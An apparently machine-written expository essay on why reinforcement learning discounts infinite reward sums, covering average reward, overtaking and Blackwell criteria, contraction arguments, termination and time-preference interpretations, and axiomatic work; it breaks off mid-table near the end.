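# Why Infinite Reward Sums Are Discounted, and What Could Replace the Discount Factor

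## Why adding up rewards forever gives no ranking

Discounting is a way of scoring a sequence of rewards that never ends. Each reward counts for slightly less than the one before it, always by the same factor, so the infinite sequence adds up to a finite number. Reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn to act from rewards, uses this score more than any other. The score is older than the field. Richard Bellman studied it in 1957, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) recount in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. Many problems do not come with a discount factor, though, and researchers have been proposing ways to do without one since about 1960.

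The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step, an agent (the decision-maker) is in some state and picks an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Nothing earlier matters, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Its state includes where the robot is, whether mail is waiting and whether the robot is carrying any. It can take actions such as moving to the next room or handing over a letter. Outcomes are uncertain because a move may fail, or because mail may arrive at any step with probability 0.2.

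A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a stationary policy bases that choice only on the current state. The policy and the starting state together determine the expected reward at every later step. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under a stationary policy and r is the vector of rewards for each state, the expected reward t steps ahead is the starting state's entry in Pᵗr. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing among reward streams, the sequences of expected rewards that policies produce. This assumes that only expected rewards matter, which rules out an agent that dislikes risk, as Jonsson (2022) points out in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*.

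Tasks that end are called episodic. *Objectives* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a vendor who has a fixed stock of concert tickets and decides, request by request, whether to sell at the standard price or wait for VIP buyers. No more money comes in after the concert, so the sum of the rewards is the revenue. Continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets, managing warehouse stock and cooling a data centre, have no natural end (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*).

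### Infinite totals

A continuing task with one state and two actions is enough to show the problem. The first action gives a reward of 1 each time, and the second gives 2. Always choosing the second is clearly better, but after n steps the totals are n and 2n, and both grow to infinity. An agent told to maximise its total reward therefore has no reason to choose the second action over the first.

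Many other reward streams tie with these two. A policy that takes the worse action for a million steps before switching also has an infinite total. So does an office robot that delivers one letter a year, if each delivery earns a positive reward and idling earns zero. Boutilier and colleagues note that when total reward has no bound, any policy can look arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad if it runs for long enough. The total can also be minus infinity. Van Roy describes a queueing system in which the reward at each step is minus the number of customers waiting. If customers keep having to wait, the total is minus infinity whether the queue is usually two people long or two hundred. If the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges.

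We can rank 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1, 1, … without any totals, because it is ahead at every step. Jonsson makes a version of this rule the first axiom for a reasonable criterion, requiring that a stream rank higher if it is never worse and somewhere better. But the axiom can't rank two streams when each is ahead at some step. This happens when one policy gives up something now for more later, which is the kind of choice that makes a theory of sequential decisions worth having.

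An undiscounted total can be well defined even when time has no end. Suppose an agent receives one reward for reaching a goal and a small penalty for every action on the way, then stays in a final state with no further rewards or penalties. No one can set a deadline in advance, but Boutilier and colleagues note that the undiscounted total is well defined as long as the policy is certain to reach the goal. The total is no longer well defined when non-negligible rewards keep arriving forever.

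### The discounted sum

The standard repair picks a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and multiplies the reward t steps away by γᵗ. The score of a stream r₀, r₁, r₂, … becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

To show that the discounted total is finite, let S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. The terms after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS, and S = 1/(1−γ). If no reward is larger than r_max in absolute value, the discounted total is at most r_max/(1−γ) in absolute value. With γ = 0.9, the stream of ones adds up to 10 and the stream of twos adds up to 20, so they no longer tie. The choice of γ doesn't affect how this pair is ranked, because 2/(1−γ) exceeds 1/(1−γ) for every permitted value.

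The same algebra shows that rewards from step τ onwards add at most γ^τ · r_max/(1−γ) to the total. Dewanto and Gallagher use this bound to replace the infinite sum with a finite one of any desired accuracy. In the office robot example, Boutilier and colleagues give the robot a reward of 10 at every stage when no mail is waiting or in its hands, and subtract 1 for every action except staying put. In a six-stage stretch, a letter arrives and the robot collects it, carries it two rooms along and delivers it. That stretch is worth 16 undiscounted and about 12.2 with γ = 0.9. Whatever the robot does afterwards, it can receive at most 10 per stage, which adds no more than about 53 after discounting, so the whole infinite history is worth less than 66.

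A common rule of thumb is that a discounting agent looks ahead 1/(1−γ) steps, called its effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This is only a rough figure because the weights shrink gradually, with no sharp drop at the horizon. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and it takes 44 steps to reach 99%. Van Roy interprets the horizon as the average lifetime of an agent that does not discount but has a probability of 1−γ of shutting down at each step. That agent's expected total reward equals the discounted total of an agent that goes on forever.

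The horizon is measured in steps, so a suitable γ depends on how often the agent acts. An internet switch of the kind Van Roy mentions may take a hundred million actions a second. For that switch, a discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of only one microsecond.

### Two streams that change places

Discounting gives every bounded stream of rewards a finite score, but it can also determine which stream ranks higher. Suppose a workshop can either keep an old machine that earns 1 at every step (stream A) or close for ten steps to install a better machine that earns 2 at every step from then on (stream B).

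Without discounting, A is ahead by 10 when the new machine starts. After step 20, both totals are 20. B's lead then grows by 1 at every step, so after 1,000 steps the totals are 1,000 for A and 1,980 for B. The discounted values are 1/(1−γ) for A and 2γ¹⁰/(1−γ) for B.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Value of A | Value of B | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 6.97 | A |
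| 0.933 | about 15 steps | 14.9 | 14.9 | level |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 20 | 23.9 | B |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 180.9 | B |

The order changes at a discount factor of about 0.933, where 2γ¹⁰ = 1. The two machines are the same in every row. Someone who picked 0.9 because it is customary would keep the old machine forever, while someone who picked 0.95 for an equally weak reason would replace it. The switching point also depends on the case. If installation took a hundred steps instead of ten, B would need a discount factor above about 0.993 to rank higher, and at 0.95 it would be worth about 0.24 against 20 for A.

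Naik and colleagues build a similar case as an MDP in which only one state offers a choice, between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. A small discount factor makes the quick reward the better choice, and a large one makes the delayed reward better. They conclude that changing the discount factor changes the problem solved by the common algorithms that estimate discounted values and then take whichever action looks best.

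### Problem or method, number or ranking

Whether that is a defect depends on where the discount factor came from. Dewanto and Gallagher separate environments with an inherent notion of discounting from those without one. In the first, γ is part of the task description and may represent an interest rate or the chance that the robot breaks down. If the workshop's γ of 0.9 is of this kind, A is the right choice even though B has the larger running total. In the second, someone adds γ to make the sum converge, so it is part of the solution method. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting. An artificial γ of 0.9 also favors A, but that choice could then be wrong, and judging whether it is requires another criterion.

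Van Roy introduces γ as an expression of time preference, which makes it part of the objective. Boutilier and colleagues call discounting a simple and elegant way to get a bounded measure, but they say one must check that it suits the problem, and they doubt that it suits many realistic tasks in artificial intelligence. The formula is the same whether γ expresses time preference or keeps the measure bounded, so it is easy to switch from one use to the other without noticing.

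Naik and colleagues want an objective function that assigns one number to each policy, so that any two policies are comparable and "the best available policy" always means something. They observe that the usual discounted definition of an optimal policy does not provide this. It asks for a policy whose discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's from every state, but two given policies may each be better from some states and worse from others. This causes no problem when the agent can choose among all policies of a finite MDP, because some policy is then best from every state. But when the problem is so large that the agent can represent only some of the policies, there may be no such policy among those it can represent.

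Jonsson requires a criterion only to be a preorder on reward streams, so no stream needs a score. In a preorder, every stream is at least as good as itself, and if u is at least as good as v and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. Two streams can be compared by their difference. For example, 2, 2, 2, … minus 1, 1, 1, … is 1 at every step, which clearly favours the first, although neither has a finite total. The ranking may be incomplete, because a preorder can leave some pairs unranked.

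The main alternatives to a fixed discount factor divide along these lines:

- The average reward criterion gives each policy a number, its long-run reward per time step, and Van Roy adds a second number, the bias, to break ties by the one-off gain or loss from where the agent starts.
- Under the overtaking criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if its running total never falls behind by a lasting amount in the long run.
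- The average overtaking criterion makes the same comparison on the time average of the difference between the running totals.
- 0-discount optimality, which Jonsson calls 1-optimality, ranks streams by the limit of the difference between their discounted values as γ approaches 1.
- A policy is Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, if it is optimal for every discount factor above some value less than 1.
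- Other weighting schemes keep the total finite with weights that do not shrink by a constant factor, such as 1/(t²+t) for the reward at step t.

In the workshop example, the first five all favour the new machine. If steps are counted from 1, the weights in the last one give A a value of 1 and B a value of about 0.18.

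## The case for discounting as a practical device

The practical case for discounting is that a discounted problem is much easier to solve than an undiscounted one, and that with γ near 1 its solution is close to the one we wanted. This argument does not require later rewards to be worth less. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002), in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning*, give these two reasons for calling discounting "a natural first step" in the study of learning methods.

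A policy's discounted value multiplied by 1−γ approaches its average reward as γ approaches 1. The workshop's new machine, for example, earns nothing for ten steps and 2 per step from then on, so its long-run average reward is 2. Its discounted value multiplied by 1−γ is 2γ¹⁰, which is 0.70 at γ = 0.9, 1.81 at 0.99 and 1.98 at 0.999.

### Average reward was already there

Average reward is about as old a criterion as discounting, so researchers did not turn to discounting for lack of an alternative. In *A Markovian decision process* (1957), Bellman studied how the recurrence for the best return behaves as the number of steps grows, a question that came out of work on replacing industrial equipment. Bellman's *Functional equations in the theory of dynamic programming. XI* (1960) covers deterministic processes in which a single decision can lead from any state to any other. It proves that the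 best N-step total grows in proportion to N, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. That rate is the best average reward, although Bellman had not proved that any lasting policy earns it.

Ronald Howard's 1960 book gave a method for finding such policies. Howard (2002) recalls that the method grew out of consulting work on the catalogue business of Sears, Roebuck and Company. He computed a policy that was predicted to raise profit by a few per cent, or several million dollars a year, and when the company adopted it, the results were close to the prediction. He had found the policy by value iteration, which improves estimates of each state's value over many rounds, but he suspected there was a more direct method. After about six months of work, he developed policy iteration, which evaluates one policy exactly, uses the result to find a better one, and repeats. It works for both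 average and discounted reward.

In 1962, David Blackwell used discounting to study the limit as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher recount that he looked for policies that are optimal for every γ close enough to 1, now called Blackwell optimal, and proved that every finite MDP has one.

Reinforcement learning researchers kept the discount factor but mostly left out the limit. In *Thinking Locally to Act Globally*, Schwartz (1993) observed that almost all learning techniques used the discounted return. A year later, Satinder Singh wrote in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes* that the field had worked "almost exclusively" on discounted sums. Boutilier and colleagues reported in their 1999 survey that discounted or total reward was still the most popular choice in artificial intelligence, though several researchers had proposed average reward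 as a better fit for planning.

From 1960 on, anyone who knew the transition probabilities and rewards could have used Howard's method instead of discounting. The claim that there was no workable alternative is much closer to the truth for a program that has to learn from experience. Schwartz's R-learning, an average-reward counterpart of the popular Q-learning algorithm, appeared only in 1993. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore reported in their 1996 survey of the field (section *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*) that R-learning seemed to have convergence problems on some MDPs. Even in 2002, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy judged that only some average-reward learning methods had an adequate justification, mostly in the case where the program stores a separate number for every state. Average-reward learning was harder to develop and justify because it lacks the mathematics that γ makes available.

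### Contraction

Value iteration stores one number per state, an estimate of the total reward still to come under the best policy. One sweep replaces each number with the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted estimate for the next state:

B[v](s) = max over actions a of { r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) }

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and B is the Bellman operator. Suppose we apply a sweep to two different sets of estimates, v and w. For any given action the rewards cancel, which leaves γ times an average of the differences between v and w. An average cannot exceed the largest of its terms, and choosing the best action in each case cannot widen the gap. Therefore

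‖B[v] − B[w]‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖,

where the bars denote the largest difference at any state. An operator with this property is a contraction. Repeated sweeps converge to the same solution from any starting estimates. There can be only one solution, since two of them would both stay put under a sweep, and the distance between them would have to be at most γ times itself, which means zero.

The inequality also guarantees a speed of convergence. After k sweeps the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error, so ln 1000 / ln(1/γ) sweeps are enough to cut it a thousandfold. That is 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999, or roughly seven effective horizons in both cases. The workshop's old machine shows that the bound can be exact. It has one state and earns 1 at every step, so with γ = 0.9 and a starting estimate of 0, the estimates run 1, 1.9, 2.71 and on towards 10, and each error is exactly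 0.9 times the last. With γ = 0.999 the true value is 1,000, and 66 sweeps bring the estimate only to 64.

Schwartz calls this long climb "ramping" and argues that it harms learning. The agent would still choose correctly if all its estimates were too low by the same amount. But estimates for different states and actions rise at different speeds, depending on how often the agent visits them, and the uneven errors can hide which action is best.

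Tsitsiklis and Van Roy use that last fact to defend discounting. They study temporal-difference learning, which adjusts its value estimates after every observed step, and assume that the policy is fixed and the estimates are weighted sums of given features. They show that when γ is near 1, the discounted version behaves almost exactly like the average-reward version, provided that one of the features is a constant and its size grows in line with 1/(1−γ). They suspect that a badly scaled constant, rather than discounting itself, explains why average reward had looked faster in some earlier experiments. The analysis does not cover an agent that keeps changing its policy as it learns, the situation that worried Schwartz.

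With γ = 1 the update is no longer a contraction, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that basic value iteration is then not guaranteed to converge. The old machine's estimates grow by 1 per sweep. The differences between states' estimates, which leave out any growth the states share, can also fail to converge. For example, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, earning 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If d is the first room's estimate minus the second's, each sweep replaces d with 1 − γd. At γ = 0.9 this converges to about 0.53. At γ = 1, d alternates between 0 and 1 forever if it starts at 0, although the true advantage of starting in the first room is 1/2.

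This obstacle can be overcome. If we change the model so that the robot stays where it is half the time, the average reward is still 1/2, but the difference now settles at 1 after one sweep. Halving that difference gives the right answer. Policy iteration also avoids the problem because it solves equations directly instead of sweeping. But someone has to recognize the problem and apply a fix, whereas a discounted method works without modification.

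### One solution, whatever the chain structure

The equation that replaces the discounted one when rewards are averaged is

g + h(s) = max over actions a of { r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) h(s′) },

where g is the average reward and h(s) is the bias of state s. If some h satisfies it, so does h plus any constant. The same difficulty turns up in the algebra for a single policy. Its discounted values come from inverting the matrix I − γP, which is always possible. The matrix I − P has no inverse, because each row of P adds up to 1 and so I − P turns any vector of equal entries into zero. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the convergence of temporal-difference learning with approximate values rests on the discounted inverse.

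One free constant does no harm, since only differences in h affect the choice of action, but there may be several. Under a fixed policy, an agent in a finite MDP eventually enters a recurrent class, a group of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. The MDP is unichain if every stationary policy produces just one such class, and multichain otherwise. Schweitzer and Federgruen show that the solutions of the undiscounted equations can have several free constants, which are not fully independent of one another. The equations then do not fully determine how states in different recurrent classes compare.

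Multichain problems can also have more than one average. Suppose a robot may start in either of two buildings with no passage between them, and it earns 1 per step in one and 3 per step in the other. No single number g describes its policy, so the single equation above is not enough, and the average-reward method has to track a separate average for each building. The discounted method works unchanged and doesn't require specifying that the buildings are separate. At γ = 0.9, it returns 10 for the first building and 30 for the second.

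A learning program usually does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate the chain structure or assume one. Schwartz's method assumes that every policy the learner considers has one average reward, whatever the starting state. He calls this intuitively plausible but concedes that it may fail in practice. It can fail even when a robot can move between all the rooms of a building, because the policy "always stay put" makes each room a recurrent class with its own average. A learner may well try such poor policies before it finds a good one. This seems the hardest technical argument for discounting to answer, because the person who would have to check the assumption usually does not know the transition probabilities either.

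### Less noise

Discounting also makes values easier to estimate from experience. Suppose every reward carries independent random noise with variance 1. The noise in the discounted total then has variance 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1−γ²). The number of trials needed to tell whether one action earns slightly more than another over the next few steps grows in proportion to that variance. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore requires nearly ten times as many trials, though the difference between the actions hardly changes.

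Using a small γ to reduce the noise from distant rewards introduces bias, because it gives less weight to all distant rewards, including any that result from the action. The table shows this bias alongside the number of sweeps required.

| Discount factor | Sweeps to cut the error a thousandfold | Variance of the noise in the total | Weight on a reward 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 5.3 | 0.005 |
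| 0.99 | about 690 | 50 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | about 6,900 | 500 | 0.95 |

Dewanto and Gallagher describe the same tradeoff for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step in directions that seem to improve it. The argument supports discounting inside an estimate but has little bearing on whether the objective should be discounted. A researcher can train with γ = 0.9 because the estimates are steadier, then choose among the trained policies by their average reward.

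### Waiting forever and replanning forever

The case so far has been about computation, but an agent that uses one of the simpler substitutes for discounting can also make bad decisions, as Hutter (2006) explains in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*.

Suppose an agent can cash in only once, and receives (k−1)/k if it does so in cycle k and nothing in any other cycle. The payment is 0 in the first cycle, 1/2 in the second and 9/10 in the tenth, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. An agent with a known lifetime of m cycles should wait until cycle m. An agent that lives forever would always do better to wait for the next cycle, a problem Hutter summarizes as "immortal agents are lazy". If it always waits, it never cashes in and receives nothing, although it could have had a payment as close to 1 as it liked.

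No date is the best one, and this problem does not come from an infinite total, since the total here is below 1 whatever the agent does. Averaging over the infinite lifetime does not help, because a single payment spread over endless cycles averages to zero, which makes every date equal to never being paid. Blackwell proved that optimal policies exist in finite MDPs, but this example is not a finite MDP. Its reward depends on the cycle number, so the state has to include that number, which can take infinitely many values.

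An obvious fix is to look only a fixed number of cycles ahead, as chess programs often do. Suppose the agent in cycle k considers only that cycle and the next. Taking the reward immediately gives (k−1)/k, but waiting one cycle gives the larger reward k/(k+1). So in cycle 3 the agent passes up 2/3 and plans to take 3/4 in cycle 4. In cycle 4, however, its window includes cycle 5, where it could get 4/5, so it waits again. This happens in every cycle, so this agent earns nothing either. A longer window only moves the planned date further into the future.

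Geometric discounting with constant γ avoids both outcomes. In cycle k, taking the reward now is at least as good as waiting one more cycle when (k−1)/k ≥ γk/(k+1), which simplifies to 1 − 1/k² ≥ γ. At γ = 0.9, this first holds in cycle 4, and the agent takes a reward of 3/4. At γ = 0.999, it first holds in cycle 32, and the agent takes 31/32.

It also sticks to its plan, for a reason that applies to any problem. Write V₁ for the discounted value seen from cycle 1 and Vₖ for the value seen from cycle k. Then

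V₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻²rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ⁻¹Vₖ.

By cycle k the agent can no longer change the earlier rewards, and the rest of V₁ is a positive multiple of Vₖ, so the same actions maximise both. The moving window lacks this property because a reward just beyond its edge has no weight in one cycle and full weight in the next.

Hutter notes that if weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only a constant discount factor gives consistent plans. He also cites evidence from psychology and economics that people weigh a day's delay more heavily now than a year from now. Someone who does this may prefer 10 pounds today to 11 tomorrow, yet prefer 11 pounds in a year and a day to 10 in a year. After a year, that person will want to switch. Weights attached to fixed dates give consistent plans without a constant factor, and Hutter's own proposal uses such weights.

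Hutter nevertheless thinks geometric discounting only appears to avoid the choice of a horizon. Half of the total weight falls within the first ln 2 / ln(1/γ) cycles, about 6.6 for γ = 0.9 and 13.5 for γ = 0.95. This window fades gradually and moves forward consistently, so it does not make the agent change its plans, but it can still be too short. Hutter says that a horizon of five is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess, and that every horizon is too short for some task.

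He also points to bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. For any γ below 1, even an agent that reasons perfectly from its evidence can settle permanently on an inferior machine. Testing the other machine means giving up some expected reward now, and discounting limits the value of anything the agent could gain later from what it learns.

Raising γ reduces the defect but cannot remove it. In the cashing-in example, the agent stops at about cycle 1/√(1−γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so in the limit the agent again waits forever. Hutter concludes that γ must be fixed below 1 in advance, and asks how anyone is supposed to do that. This seems a fair criticism of discounting as a universal method. It is a weaker criticism for a single finite MDP, where Blackwell's theorem guarantees that some γ below 1 is high enough, though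 finding that γ is a separate problem.

### Desire or necessity

Critics tend to accept most of the technical points but object to what people infer from them. Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, asks whether researchers discount "out of desire or necessity" and answers that it is neither. His other paper from that year gives good evidence that desire is not the reason. Researchers trained their programs to maximize discounted reward, but when they graphed how well the programs had learned, they mainly plotted cumulative or average reward without discounting.

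Schwartz offers R-learning itself as evidence that discounting is unnecessary. The program keeps a running estimate of the average reward and subtracts it from each reward it receives. The adjusted rewards average out to zero, so their sum has no steady drift that γ would need to control. Researchers also don't have to tune γ for every new domain. R-learning showed that learning without a discount factor was possible but, given the assumption about starting states and the convergence problems reported in 1996, not yet that it could be done with the same guarantees.

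In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) described discounting as "a kind of mathematical hack dating back to Bellman". They allow that it may suit highly unpredictable settings such as financial markets. They object to its use in robotics, where costs are physical quantities such as time or energy and an arbitrary discount factor has little engineering meaning. Many robotics tasks end at a goal, so their total cost is finite without discounting.

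Discounting can also make it optimal never to reach the goal. In one paper's example, a robot starts at position 0 of a corridor and has to reach position 5. Each move costs 1 more than the number of the position it starts from, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0 forever, at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, pushing has an infinite total cost, so the robot should make the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing costs 10 and the trip costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay at the wall. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 fixes this, because pushing then costs 20 and the trip costs 13.1. But if the goal is at position 7 and the costs continue in the same way, the trip costs 22.9 at 0.95, and staying at the wall is optimal again.

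## The case that the discount factor describes something real

Discounting is justified if γ represents a fact about the world, such as the risk of a breakdown, or someone's preference about time. The robot that pushes against a wall forever looks foolish because nothing in its task justifies a discount factor of 0.9. But if it had a 10% chance of breaking down after every step, and a breakdown ended its penalties, staying at the wall would give it a lower expected total penalty.

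### A chance of ending at every step

Suppose a task continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise ends for good, whatever the agent has done. The agent is certain to collect the first reward, r₀. It collects r₁ only if the task survives one step, which has probability γ, and it collects the reward at step t only if the task survives t steps, which has probability γᵗ. The expected total, with no reward discounted, is therefore

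r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

which is the discounted value. Dewanto and Gallagher give examples of such endings that the agent does not control, including someone shutting down a robot or an engine failing because of the weather.

A constant γ may be inaccurate when the risk of termination depends on the state or the action, and the error can be large. Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, earning 2 per step with a 10% chance of wrecking itself each time, or slowly, earning 1 per step with a 2% chance. It lasts 10 steps on average when driving fast and 50 when driving slowly, so the expected totals are 20 and 50. A constant γ instead gives 2/(1−γ) and 1/(1−γ), which favours fast driving at every value of γ. The remedy is to include the risk in the model by giving each action its own probability of leading to a "wrecked" state. The expected undiscounted total is then finite, so no discount factor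 is needed.

The identity also fails when the risk is uncertain. If the risk per step is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the chance of surviving the first step is 94.5%. An agent that has survived 50 steps almost certainly faces the lower risk, and its chance of surviving the next one is about 98.9%, so no constant γ fits both figures.

A related identity holds for a task that restarts instead of ending. Suppose that after each step the task returns to its starting state with probability 1−γ, which divides the agent's experience into independent runs. The expected reward in one run is the discounted value v, by the calculation above, and a run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. The long-run average reward per step is therefore v divided by 1/(1−γ), or (1−γ)v. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to extend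 a result about the difficulty of planning from discounted to average reward.

In the workshop example, suppose that at each step there is a 0.1 probability that a fire destroys any new machine and returns the workshop to its starting point. Investing then earns about 0.70 per step on average, while the old machine earns 1. With the fires, this figure is exact, not just a limit as γ approaches 1.

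### A preference for earlier rewards

Economists usually trace discounted utility to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's paper was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. Discounting fits money well because (1−γ)/γ can be read as an interest rate. If each step in the workshop example is a year, the switching point of γ = 0.933 corresponds to an interest rate of about 7.2%. The choice ought to depend on γ here, because the new machine is worth ten years of lost income at lower rates, while at higher rates the owner does better to keep the old machine and invest what it earns.

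People may also want good things sooner for reasons that have nothing to do with interest. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived this kind of impatience from five assumptions about a numerical score for endless streams of consumption. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives them in symbols. In words, they are:

- **Continuity:** a slight change to a stream changes its score only slightly.
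- **Sensitivity:** a change in the first period alone can change the score.
- **Non-complementarity:** the ranking of options for the first period does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period.
- **Stationarity:** if two streams have the same first period, dropping it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their order unchanged.
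- **Boundedness:** there is a best stream and a worst stream.

Koopmans showed that these assumptions imply impatience for broad classes of streams. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) derives the full discounted sum, with a unique discount factor below 1, from a cleaner set of conditions. It strengthens non-complementarity so that how someone trades off today against tomorrow does not depend on anything later. It also repairs a flaw in Koopmans' work, where he never said which streams the ranking covered and his assumptions unintentionally ruled out unbounded utility.

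Stationarity is what makes the discount factor constant. Write U(x) for the score of a stream x, and (a, x) for the stream that starts with a and continues with x. Stationarity means that U(a, x) and U(x) rank all continuations x in the same way. Given the independence conditions, the two scales can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so

U(a, x) = u(a) + γU(x).

Applying this repeatedly gives u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …, with the same γ at every step.

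Impatience, meaning γ below 1, follows only if we also require every stream to have a finite score. Suppose a good period has u = 1 and a bad one u = 0. A stream with n good periods followed by bad ones scores 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹. An endless stream of good periods must score at least as much as any of these. Since its score must be finite, the sums cannot grow without bound, so γ must be less than 1.

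In the version by Bleichrodt and colleagues, part of that requirement is that every stream is exactly as good as some constant stream. With γ = 0.9, a single reward of 1 followed by zeros is as good as 0.1 forever. Comparing undiscounted running totals, an approach that dates to Frank Ramsey's 1928 theory of saving, violates this condition because it ranks the single reward above 0 forever but below any positive constant, however small. Someone who doubts that infinite streams need finite scores can therefore accept stationarity and still reject impatience. The argument mainly restates the convergence problem as an axiom and is weaker as evidence about what people want.

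Stationarity may also not describe people accurately. Someone who minds a one-day delay more if it starts today than if it starts a year from now violates it. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it the model's most critical empirical condition, and observed violations have led economists to develop alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

### When the factor has to vary

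Koopmans's streams contain no actions and no chance. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what rational preferences look like for an agent that has both. The preferences are over "prospects", each of which combines a starting state with a policy. Four of the seven axioms are the standard ones for expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced. The other three are specific to sequential choice:

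- Two policies are equally good from a state if they produce the same behaviour from there.
- The agent ranks future policies in the same way before and after it takes its next action (dynamic consistency).
- Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good, in the limit, as following the first policy forever (horizon continuity).

Because of dynamic consistency, the utilities before and after an action rank the same lotteries in the same way. Two expected-utility scales that do this can differ only in zero point and unit, so the utility of taking action a in state s equals

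R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × (expected utility from the next state).

The multiplier Γ(s,a) is positive but need not be the same for every state and action. A constant γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms do not require it.

Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb. From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. With a constant γ, the reward for that extra step must be 70 − 80γ, so staying on the middle path forever is worth (70 − 80γ)/(1−γ). From the high path, going down at once is worth 70 and going down one step later is worth 60, so staying on the high path forever is worth (60 − 70γ)/(1−γ). The middle path is therefore worth 10 more than the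 high path at every γ, even though the agent's utility for the high path is 50 higher.

The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* shows that letting the multiplier vary removes the conflict. One solution uses 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for everything else. These multipliers could also describe risk. A multiplier of 0.5 would fit a high path on which every step has an even chance of ending the walk.

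The multiplier can even exceed 1. Earlier work, including Epstein (1983), ruled this out by assuming that every conceivable sequence has bounded utility. Pitis objects that an agent need not evaluate impossible sequences, such as a chess game that repeats the same opening move forever. If each attempt to stay on the high path succeeded only half the time, a multiplier of 1.5 there would still give finite expected utility, because 1.5 × 1/2 is less than 1.

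A constant γ can still reproduce the best behaviour. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to 1, one can choose rewards that make the agent's optimal policy optimal in an ordinary discounted MDP, with the same optimal utilities. That MDP may rank worse policies incorrectly, which matters if the agent never finds the best one. Because any γ in this range works, someone who watches only an optimal agent, without knowing its rewards, cannot tell which γ it has.

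### Rational preferences with no discounting

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over finite histories of observations and actions. They add a fifth axiom to the four for expected utility. It requires that putting the same transition t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the transition. The preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a reward and a discount factor for each transition can represent them.

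Here γ = 1 is as rational as any other value. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you get a wonderful holiday or a dull one, and you must choose in advance which one would start a day late. With γ = 1 you do not care, because a day's wait is equally likely either way, but with γ below 1 you would rather delay the dull one.

Koopmans's argument against γ = 1 does not apply to finite histories, because their totals are finite. For policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues count one as at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high at every step from some point on. They prove that with γ = 1 a policy with a higher average reward always ranks higher, and that between policies with equal averages the one with the higher bias does. This rule leaves some policies unranked. For example, the streams 2, 0, 2, 0, … and 1.5, 1, 1, 1, … alternate in having the higher running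 total, so neither is at least as good as the other. Pitis allows γ = 1 only for tasks that end, because horizon continuity fails otherwise. Whether rationality requires discounting therefore depends on what conditions one places on comparisons between infinite streams.

### Two preferences in one agent

A combination of preferences may not have a constant γ, even if each preference does. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows this with an example called the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3. It discounts play with γ = 0.5 and work with γ = 0.9, and it values a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

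| Plan | Value today |
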